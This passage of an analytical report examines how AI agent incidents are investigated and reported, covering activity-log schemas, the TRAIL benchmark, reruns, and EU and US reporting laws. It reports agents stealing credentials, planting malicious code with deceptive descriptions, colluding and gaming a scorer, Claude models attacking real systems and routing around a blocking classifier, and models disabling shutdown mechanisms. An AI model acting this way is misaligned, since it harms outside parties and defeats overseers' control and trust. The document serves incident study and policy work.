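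| The agent chose the number on file but entered the other one | Cognitive (execution) | Perhaps the chain of thought; reruns |

By itself, the log can confirm only that the standing instructions left out the check, and only if the firm recorded the text of those instructions. It can't distinguish among the four cognitive errors, because they all produce the same payment.

Investigators therefore need more than activity logs. Ezell and colleagues add system documentation, with access to the system itself where necessary, and information about the tools. They also match each item to the causes it can reveal. Change logs help only with system factors, and tool information only with contextual ones. The model's reasoning text and actions can help with all three groups of causes, so the activity log is the most broadly useful kind of information, though it can't replace the other two.

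Even a developer with full documentation of its own system may be unsure what went wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had all its own training records, yet it could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause the problem.

### Finding the step that went wrong

An investigator has to find where a run went wrong before asking why. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this from structured records. The researchers collected 148 agent runs as OpenTelemetry traces, with 1,987 spans in total. In some runs, a group of agents researched questions on the web. In others, a single agent fixed software bugs under constraints, such as limits on output length, that the researchers added to provoke mistakes.

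Four people with experience of debugging logs marked 841 errors in 575 of the spans. They labeled each error with its location and a category, such as misreading a tool's output or drifting from the goal. The best model tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11% on identifying both the category and the location. Some of the traces were too long for the models to take in at once.

That score dates from the spring of 2025 and is weak evidence of how current models would perform. A year later, *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) used the same benchmark to test a newer method of diagnosis. According to the paper, the bug-fixing traces are much longer than the web-research traces and contain more tool calls per task, which makes errors harder to locate.

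The errors in TRAIL also vary in how much text an investigator needs to find them. In one, a model provider rejected a request because the agent had sent too many, and the span's status message includes that reason. In another, the agent wrote that it would now call a search agent, but its code only printed the task. An investigator has to compare the agent's reasoning with its code to find this error. A trace with OpenTelemetry's default settings could still contain the rejected request but would leave out the text needed to find the second error.

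TRAIL can't show whether the common format helped, because all its traces are structured, with no plain-text versions for comparison. The format could even hinder analysis, since language models struggled with structured data in earlier research cited by Deshpande and colleagues. A fair test would give the same models the same incidents in both formats, with identical information in each.

Newer models can find relevant events in far larger records, but they may still misjudge what they find. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent in the OpenAI incident that used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because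 other agents on the message board had approved the change.

The researchers found that their analysts, which ran on one of the models involved in the attack, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The researchers saw no sign that the analysts were lying but couldn't rule it out. In this case the analyst had found the right event, and a better record of it would not have corrected its judgement.

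### What the reasoning text can add

The same incident shows why investigators want the chain of thought. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the agents' goal was to steal test solutions. But Wijk and colleagues, who had the chains of thought, concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked.

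An action log alone would have left the agents' behavior puzzling. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They still kept looking for ways to cheat, and the attack on Hugging Face began about two days later.

The agents' messages and reasoning explain the attack. The agents had read the paper describing the test and inferred that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in an unintended way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never implemented this check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with the flags they already had. A list of tool calls without their text would not have revealed the mistaken assumption that helped cause the attack.

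Impossible tasks were also a cause. The test's creators estimate that about 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given one of these programs by mistake.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

Reasoning text can also lead investigators to the wrong conclusion. In July 2026, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by its models. Claude had regularly called the internet a simulation in its chain of thought, and the company concluded that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise.

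In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. It now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The July analysis had covered the same three incidents. Anthropic changed its explanation because it read the transcripts more closely and ran a series of experiments.

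After Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, without its context, to separate copies of the model and asked whether the result came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real, but in the original run the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, so something about the run had affected its interpretation.

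The company also resampled the runs. It cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited the model's latest input or output, and had the model continue from there many times to see how often its behaviour changed.

| Model and starting point | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the PyPI plan | None | Left the permitted environment in about 45% of reruns |
| | Signs that the internet was real | Still about 45% |
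| | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never pursued the original upload route; looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
| Opus 4.7, attacking a real company | None | Continued to access the company's systems in about 69% |
| | A record showing that the company had existed for years | About 67% |
| | A notice that access was not permitted | About 23%, almost all of it only reading |
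| | An instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Internal research model, on recognising a real company | None | Backed off within ten actions in 5.5% |
| | Details changed to make the company look fictional | 0% |
| | A statement in the model's own reasoning that the target was real | 100% |

When Mythos 5 saw signs of a real internet, the share of reruns in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted just as often. If its stated belief in a simulation had been the main cause of its actions, weakening that belief should have made them less frequent. The belief did have some effect, since an outright statement that the setting was real stopped the original plan.

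Opus 4.7, by contrast, acknowledged in its chain of thought that the company was real, so more evidence of this made almost no difference. It had assumed that the company was a permitted target, and it mostly stopped when the edited transcript contradicted that assumption. An action log would show only that both models attacked outsiders' systems.

A single run can be misleading. In the original transcript, the research model recognised a real company and stopped, but the reruns suggest that this was partly luck. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of making the model stop, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. If the decisions depend on each other, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

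Another test examined whether Mythos 5 carried on partly because it had already started. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. The record included the reminder in both cases, so logging that an agent had received an instruction wouldn't show how much the instruction still influenced it.

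Anthropic also examined the models' activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes text. One tool translates activations into written descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in the text for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The model's internal state might not have matched its words, but the tool's descriptions can contain made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

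The reruns also have limits. In the longer ones, another Claude model had to imitate the tools' replies, and a rerun that starts halfway through may continue the bad behaviour already in the transcript. Anthropic still trusts chains of thought and models' answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That is a little surprising after July, although the September findings don't depend on any one method.

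Researchers also can't easily use a new simulation to learn what a model would do if it were convinced that its victims were real. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs of a simulated hacking exercise, but in each of those runs it treated the situation as fake in some way, this time correctly.

### Keeping the reasoning separate

Anthropic also found that including the model's reasoning in a record can make a monitor flag far fewer actions. One of the monitors that would have missed the PyPI incident flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's talk of a simulation. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed, leaving only the user's messages, tool calls and results.

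But removing the reasoning would not always help. In the research model's incident, the monitor raised an alarm because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. The monitor flagged none of the user's messages, the tool calls or the results, perhaps because the harm was hard to recognise from those alone.

A schema could make both cases easier to handle by storing reasoning in its own field. An investigator could then examine the actions first, form a view of what happened, and compare that view with the agent's explanation. Unstructured transcripts also allow this, but someone has to correctly separate the reasoning from the rest of the text in each company's format.

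### What a root-cause investigation needs

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, calls investigating why a model acted as it did "model forensics". The central difficulty is that many motives can produce the same behaviour. The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the behaviour disappeared when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths.

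The post distinguishes mistakes, in which an AI system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which the system knows it is violating the user's intent and proceeds anyway. Anthropic's case is a useful contrast to the post's ten examples because the innocent explanation came first and became less convincing with further investigation.

To rerun an incident, investigators need at least the message history and snapshots of the file system, according to the post. Ordinary agent spans don't include such snapshots. If the agent used live services, even the history and snapshots may not be enough, because those services will have changed. Investigators can ask a language model to simulate the services' replies, as Anthropic did, but they then have to consider whether the simulation affected the result. To make reruns easier, Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include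 settings such as the temperature and random seed.

Investigators also need the model itself. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal OpenAI research model, which the company deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Wijk and colleagues could not query it. One researcher told them that the agents' training had encouraged collaboration in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed requests on the message board. Examining that idea was outside the scope of the investigation, and the investigators couldn't have tested it experimentally without the model.

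METR published a post on 28 July 2026 about how outsiders could investigate such incidents. As The Decoder reports, METR wants an investigation to establish:

- which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards active
- how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people and whether different agents colluded
- whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances
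- whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether it appeared suddenly
- whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

A good record could address much of the first two points if it included the safeguards and the text. The other three require experiments or information about training.

METR therefore asks for the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also wants complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with AI classifiers. For the deepest investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but narrower ones could supply basic facts sooner.

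Even a developer with access to its own models and training data may not find a definite answer. Anthropic used classifiers to search for similar behaviour but found no definitive root cause. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while treating reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. Milder forms of biased reasoning were more common but didn't increase during training.

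### What a record can settle without a motive

Supporters of activity records can reply that investigators can learn a great deal from an incident without knowing the agent's motive. A complete log can show the order of events, the systems and data affected, and the controls that failed. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That conclusion would hold whether Claude was confused, biased or reckless.

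In the oldest of its four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could no longer complete the exercise. It tried to end the task with a command, but the command failed because the harness was misconfigured. It tried to give up seven more times and eventually broke into an outsider's machine. A plain record of the failed commands could have revealed the fault in the harness.

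Reruns of the research model's incident support the same remedy. When Anthropic gave that model a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. An investigator could have found from one incident's log that the agent had no such option, then used another incident's transcript to test whether adding one would help.

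The motive can still affect which control works. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, has a classifier that can block dangerous actions before they run. Anthropic calculates that the classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after being blocked, whereas Mythos 5 often tried a similar action to get around the block. Anthropic expects the classifier would have broadly succeeded against both models, but a more capable model that behaved like Mythos 5 might need stronger restrictions.

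A report form could allow for this by asking for the sequence of events, scope and failed controls separately from the suspected cause. The company would also state whether its evidence for the cause was the agent's own explanation, a rerun or something else. Anthropic could then have filed the facts in July and noted that its explanation rested on Claude's chain of thought, warning readers that the explanation might change.

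## What do AI incident reporting laws ask for, and could activity records supply it?

The main AI laws require companies to keep logs or report incidents, but none requires activity records in a common format. The EU's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk and lets the company choose nearly all the fields to record. California and New York require large developers to report certain incidents but not to keep an activity log. Agent activity records could supply part of the information required in the reports, mainly the identity of the model, the text it received and produced, and much of the sequence of events. They contain much less information about how serious the harm was, which often determines whether a company has to report.

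The invoice firm would probably have no duty to report under any of these laws. Paying suppliers isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act, and a loss of €1,840 is far below the American thresholds. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so an agent that ranks job applications makes a better example. Suppose a software company builds such an agent on another developer's model and sells it to an employer. After an update, the agent starts marking down applicants who have taken parental leave. Under the AI Act, the software company is the system's "provider" and the employer is its "deployer".

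### Logs without a format

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and must help the provider monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. The provider decides which events to log for these purposes. The hiring agent's provider could log every score with the application text, or only the time and the final ranking, and argue that either is enough.

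The article lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, which includes those that pick out faces in a crowd. Their logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identities of the people who verified the result. The last requirement resembles the approval field that OpenTelemetry and OCSF lack, but it doesn't apply to other systems, such as hiring agents.

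Advisers have also suggested fields to record. The appliedAI Institute recommends inputs, outputs, timestamps, expected outputs and changes by users. Those fields would suit a program that scores one application at a time. Records for an agent that also searches the web and emails applicants would need to include tool calls and permissions as well.

Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, although other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Article 26 puts a similar duty on deployers. Neither article covers a developer that only supplies the underlying model, so it could delete its server logs sooner. However, the Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. If that agreement named a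 common schema, the provider would receive the developer's records in a form it could read.

Six months is short compared with the time regulators have to act. Where one company develops both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for the AI Act, is usually the supervisor. Under the amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026, the office can use its enforcement powers over those systems for five years after an infringement. It can order a company to retain data, but that doesn't help if the company has already deleted the logs. An applicant who complained in the eighth month might find that nobody still had the record of their score.

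The amending regulation also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, obtain documentation in a "machine-readable format" through the market regulator. The documentation probably includes logs. But two vendors' machine-readable files can still use different field names, which would make it hard for the authority to compare their hiring agents.

None of these logging duties applies yet. The amendments moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because technical standards were delayed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation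 Timeline*.

One relevant standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging in AI systems. In 2025 it became a Draft International Standard, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment on the text. The draft describes common logging capabilities and an information model, so it is closer to a schema than anything in Article 12. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirement it covers. If the EU adopted ISO/IEC 24970 as a harmonised standard, many companies would have a reason to use it, even though the law would still allow other formats. The more precisely the standard defines names and meanings, especially for tool calls, the more this would help investigators.

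### When a company has to report

Four sets of rules matter most for incidents involving agents. The "Code" in the table is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest | National market regulator, or the AI Office | 2 August 2026, but see below |
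| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
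| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlawful discrimination by the hiring agent could count as a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. The employer would have to tell the provider first, and the provider would have up to 15 days to report.

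Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, that period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report sooner if it has already established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later, which matters because few companies could explain an agent's behaviour in two weeks.

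An agent's activity record can't show when a company became aware of an incident. OpenAI's staff, for example, found the agents' message board more than three weeks before they connected the agents with Hugging Face. A regulator applying Article 73 to such a case would need to know who saw each alert and what they understood from it. That information is in ticketing systems, messages and people's memories, which a schema for agent actions doesn't cover.

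After reporting, the provider has to investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For an agent, this would mean keeping the exact model, instructions and harness as well as the logs, since investigators may want to rerun the incident. Even a provider rushing to fix the hiring agent would have to inform the regulator before overwriting the faulty version.

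It is hard to say which systems Article 73 covers today. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* says the article applies from 2 August 2026, but the Institute's *Article 12* gives later dates for logging, and the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk have those same later dates. The reporting duty therefore seems to have little practical effect until December 2027. A provider that waits until then to design its logs may have nothing useful to attach to its first report.

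The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and a reporting template in September 2025, and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026, but the Commission had still not published it when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the timetable that summer. The template has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*.

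DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, found many of the terms in the definition of a serious incident undefined or vague, so clearer guidance would help. A log could show that the hiring agent gave 40 applicants lower scores, but the provider's lawyers would still have to decide whether this breached a fundamental right. For banks, that decision could determine whether they file a report under the AI Act as well as under financial cyber rules, because according to A&O Shearman, AI incidents in financial services lead to the additional report only if they involve fundamental rights.

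### Reports on the most capable models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The article doesn't set a deadline in days or list the contents of a report, but the Code does both.

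OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. It asks for nine kinds of information:

1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. the model involved
5. the material available about the model's involvement
6. the company's response
7. any action the company recommends to the authorities
8. an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs, the outputs and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around
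9. related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses.

Item 8 requires much of the text that OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. Item 9 requires records of more than the incident itself, because a company can find earlier near misses only if it kept the records of runs in which nothing went badly wrong.

After the first report, the Code calls for updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. This schedule fits what happened at Anthropic, whose explanation of its incidents changed between July and September. The Code also calls for companies to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. This helps only with incidents that a company has already recognised, so an ordinary deletion policy could still erase a transcript that nobody has connected with an incident.

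The Commission published a separate template for these reports on 4 November 2025. According to act legal, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't cover these reports, so a company that develops a general-purpose model and also sells a high-risk agent built on it may have to follow two sets of instructions for the same event.

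The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches, which includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, best fits the 2026 incidents. The definition used for high-risk systems has no equivalent category. If the Code's category applied to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had five days to report after learning that its models were involved. Counted from its discovery of the credentials on 20 July, the deadline would have been 25 July. Whether the duty covered an internal test is now in dispute.

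### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines by a training run of more than 10^26 operations. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
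- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The fourth excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it. It is the only one that doesn't require physical harm or a catastrophe, so it comes closest to a duty to report near misses.

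The 2026 incidents show how high these thresholds are. Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the attack on Hugging Face, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The fourth category might apply, because OpenAI's agents used an improvised message board against the rules and sometimes falsified tool calls. But someone would have to decide whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, whether the hacking test was designed to elicit that behaviour, and whether the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Complete transcripts would be valuable evidence on the first question. The second depends on the purpose of the test, and the third on a forecast.

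The state's form must have fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A log could supply the date, and it could also supply the internal-use answer if the schema had a field for the setting of each run. An AI model could draft the description from the log for a person to check. A log could not supply the reasons by itself, because they are a legal argument.

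New York's RAISE Act was amended to bring it closer to SB 53. It similarly requires a date, reasons and a short description, but within 72 hours. A good activity record may be more useful under this deadline than under California's, because staff would have only three days to find the relevant runs. Neither state requires the developer to keep such a record or attach one to the report.

Federal law imposes no general duty to report AI incidents. Senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025 to set up a federal programme for testing advanced systems, but neither it nor any other federal bill on frontier AI appears to have become law by early December 2026. SB 53 allows California's emergency office to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. If Congress does act, developers could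 then send one report instead of two, and Congress or a federal agency would have more influence than California over its format.

### What the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission's questions about the summer's incidents are the best indication so far of what a regulator wants to know. OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 9 October the Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on loss-of-control incidents.

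Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told that panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests cover security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question is whether models run in environments that they can't break out of.

Activity records could help with that question only if they include observed network traffic, since Anthropic's test environments were meant to be offline but were not. For monitoring, records could show which runs a company checked and when. External evaluation depends mostly on contracts and access, which an agent's log doesn't record.

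*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches affected organisations based in the EU. A log alone may not show this. It would normally contain a network address, but that address may belong to a cloud company that serves customers in many countries, so the developer has to find out who was using it. Fifteen systems ran the malicious package that Claude uploaded to PyPI, and a full answer would require tracing the owner of each.

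Stanciuc also cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds an infringement, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents because they happened during testing. The Act exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development (quoted in Osborne Clarke, 2026). A separate provision exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The argument is fairly strong for OpenAI because almost all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model.

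These exemptions may not protect a company. One that plans to sell a model, or to use what it learns in products, may struggle to show that research was the model's sole purpose. The second exemption ends once the model is on the market, so it offers less protection for tests of models that customers can already use. It also excludes testing in real-world conditions, although the Act seems to mean planned trials, not an agent that gets out by accident. According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which on that view would be an infringement whatever the status of the individual test.

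The exemption seems hardest to justify when a test harms outside organisations, because they bear the same loss whether the agent was a product or an experiment. But the Act doesn't clearly distinguish these tests from others, and a court may have to settle the question. A record of the exact model, its release status and the purpose of the run would at least give both sides the same facts to argue from. Companies should log the purpose when the run starts, because after an incident they would have an incentive to call it research.

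The Commission can also obtain more than records. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* covers rules, in force since 10 August 2026, on how providers must give the Commission technical access to a general-purpose model and how the Commission appoints independent experts. With that access and the transcripts, the experts could in principle do the kind of reruns that Anthropic used to revise its explanation.

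### From the record to the report

Two proposals that are not law list what an AI incident report should contain. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, on matters such as the harm, the people affected, the industry and the AI system's task. The European Commission says it seeks to align its own approach with the OECD's work. *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime* (2025), by Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a shorter set of components covering the type of event, the harm, technical data, the context and those affected.

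The table combines the contents that the Code requires with those in these two proposals, grouping similar items. The third column assumes that the company uses OpenTelemetry or OCSF and has turned on text capture.

| Report field | Source | Where a record could supply it | Who or what can fill it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and system involved | Code, OECD, CSET | `gen_ai.response.model`, or `ai_model` in OCSF; agent name and version | Software |
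| Inputs and outputs that led to the incident | Code | Messages, tool arguments and tool results | Software, once someone has identified the run |
| Start and end | Code, OECD | Times of the spans | Software in part: the harm may start or end outside the run |
| Chain of events | Code, CSET | Nested spans and tool calls | Software in part: people choose the relevant steps and add those outside the harness |
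| Safeguards that failed | Code | Refusals and errors; neither schema has a field for the version of the safeguards | Software in part |
| Related near misses | Code | A search of earlier traces | Software in part: people decide what counts as related |
| Industry and use | OECD, CSET | No standard agent field; the company could add one when it sets up the agent | Software in part |
| Kind of harm | Code, OECD, CSET | None | People |
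| Severity | OECD, CSET | OCSF's `severity_id` rates the event, not the harm | People |
| People and organisations affected | Code, OECD, CSET | Names and addresses in the text give a list to start from | People |
| Cause | Code, CSET | Instructions and chain of thought, as evidence | People, often after reruns |
| Response and recommendations | Code | None | People |

By this count, software could fill in two of the twelve fields and help with another five, while the remaining five need human judgement. The count depends on how the rows are divided, and some fields take far more work than others. Copying a model's name takes a second, but Wijk and colleagues needed six days and a great deal of AI assistance to reconstruct a chain of events. A schema would probably save the most time on the five fields that software can partly fill in.

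In the hiring case, the records could identify the model, the date of the update and every applicant the agent scored afterward. An analyst could extract the applications that mentioned parental leave and compare their scores with those of the other applications. This is much easier if each score has its own field. If the agent wrote its assessments only as prose, the analyst would first have to convert them into a comparable form.

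The list of scored applicants would include people who weren't harmed, however. Some would have missed an interview anyway, and others may have been interviewed despite a lower score. To estimate who lost the chance of an interview, the provider could run the same applications through the previous version, and the employer would have to say where it had set the cut-off. Lawyers would then assess whether the difference was unlawful. Every scoring event might have had an OCSF rating of "informational", because the software worked without an error.

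A person also has to notice the problem before anyone can report it. Each run of the hiring agent might look normal by itself, with the discrimination visible only across hundreds of runs. Consistent records would let people compare those runs, but someone would have to think of checking for parental leave. Making this comparison possible is a stronger reason for structured logging than saving time on the report.

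A common schema such as OCSF seems excessive for the first report under the American laws, since companies can write a date and a short statement without one. It would be more useful for the EU's longer reports and later information requests, because a regulator that receives several companies' logs has to interpret them all. OpenAI and Anthropic each supplied documents that the AI Office considered inadequate. With a common record, they might have answered some of its questions sooner, though not those about security arrangements or outside testing.

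The EU could encourage a common format without changing Article 12. The Commission could use its unfinished guidance to ask providers to attach a log extract with named fields, or the standards bodies could specify those fields in a harmonised standard. Either could sensibly start with the few fields that software can fill in reliably, such as the model version, the times of actions, the tool calls and the setting of the run. Making severity or cause a compulsory field in the log itself would encourage automated guesses.

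## What do cyber incident disclosure rules teach?

Cyber regulators have spent years trying to get comparable reports from companies whose logs differ, mostly by standardising the report and letting companies keep their own log formats. The best evidence on the results comes from the United States, where listed companies must file some reports publicly. Those companies have generally reported quickly and given few details.

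### Four rules and their readers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates listed companies on behalf of investors. The SEC (2023) adopted a rule to "enhance and standardize" what these companies disclose about cybersecurity. They must report an incident if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 to require companies to report cyberattacks. The government had relied on companies to volunteer this information, and incidents such as the one at Colonial Pipeline had shown how much it might be missing, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CIRCIA reports will go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which can warn other likely targets.

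The EU has two main sets of rules for reporting cyber incidents. The NIS2 directive covers important sectors such as energy, transport and health. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, which report under it instead of NIS2.

| Rule | Trigger | Clock | Contents | Records to keep | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K | A cyber incident that the company judges material | 4 business days from that judgement | Nature, scope, timing, and actual or likely impact | No separate duty | In force since 18 December 2023 |
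| CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonably believing the incident occurred; 24 hours from paying | Proposed: systems affected, attack methods, impact and response | Proposed: relevant data, for two years after the last report | Not in force |
| NIS2 | A significant incident, including one that could have caused severe disruption | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a notification, a month more for a final report | First, any suspected malice or cross-border effect; then severity; then the cause | None in the reporting article | In force through national laws; most countries missed the October 2024 deadline |
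| DORA | A major incident involving information technology | 4 hours from classifying it as major, and at most 24 from becoming aware of it; two later reports | A common template, filled in over three stages | A record of every such incident, major or not | Applies since 17 January 2025 |

CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final CIRCIA rule and sent it to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Even if the White House has since cleared it, a major rule normally takes effect at least 60 days after publication. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

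The record-keeping part of CISA's 2024 proposal is the closest of these to a rule about activity records. After an incident, a company would have to keep relevant log entries, network data and copies of affected disks in their original format, but would not have to create any records it didn't already have. CISA therefore planned to ask companies to report the same kinds of facts, but not to keep their logs in a common format.

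### What investors have learned

In about the first year of the SEC's rule, 26 companies reported incidents under Item 1.05, which is for material incidents, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025). Only seven identified a material impact in their first filing, and two more did so in an amendment. The other 17 did not identify any material impact.

In May 2024, an SEC official asked companies to use a category other than Item 1.05, such as Item 8.01 ("Other Events"), for incidents they had not judged material. Companies changed their behaviour quickly. Until then, 17 companies had used Item 1.05, and six had used Item 8.01 since the start of 2024. Over the rest of the year, nine used Item 1.05 and 28 used Item 8.01.

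Other studies also found little detail in the disclosures. IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025) summarizes the law firm Paul Hastings' review of 75 disclosures from 48 companies between December 2023 and October 2024. The number of disclosed incidents rose by 60% after the rule took effect, but fewer than 10% came with a description of the material impact. That is lower than Debevoise's nine in 26, presumably because Paul Hastings did not limit its count to Item 1.05. Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found that companies filed quickly but disclosed little more than the minimum.

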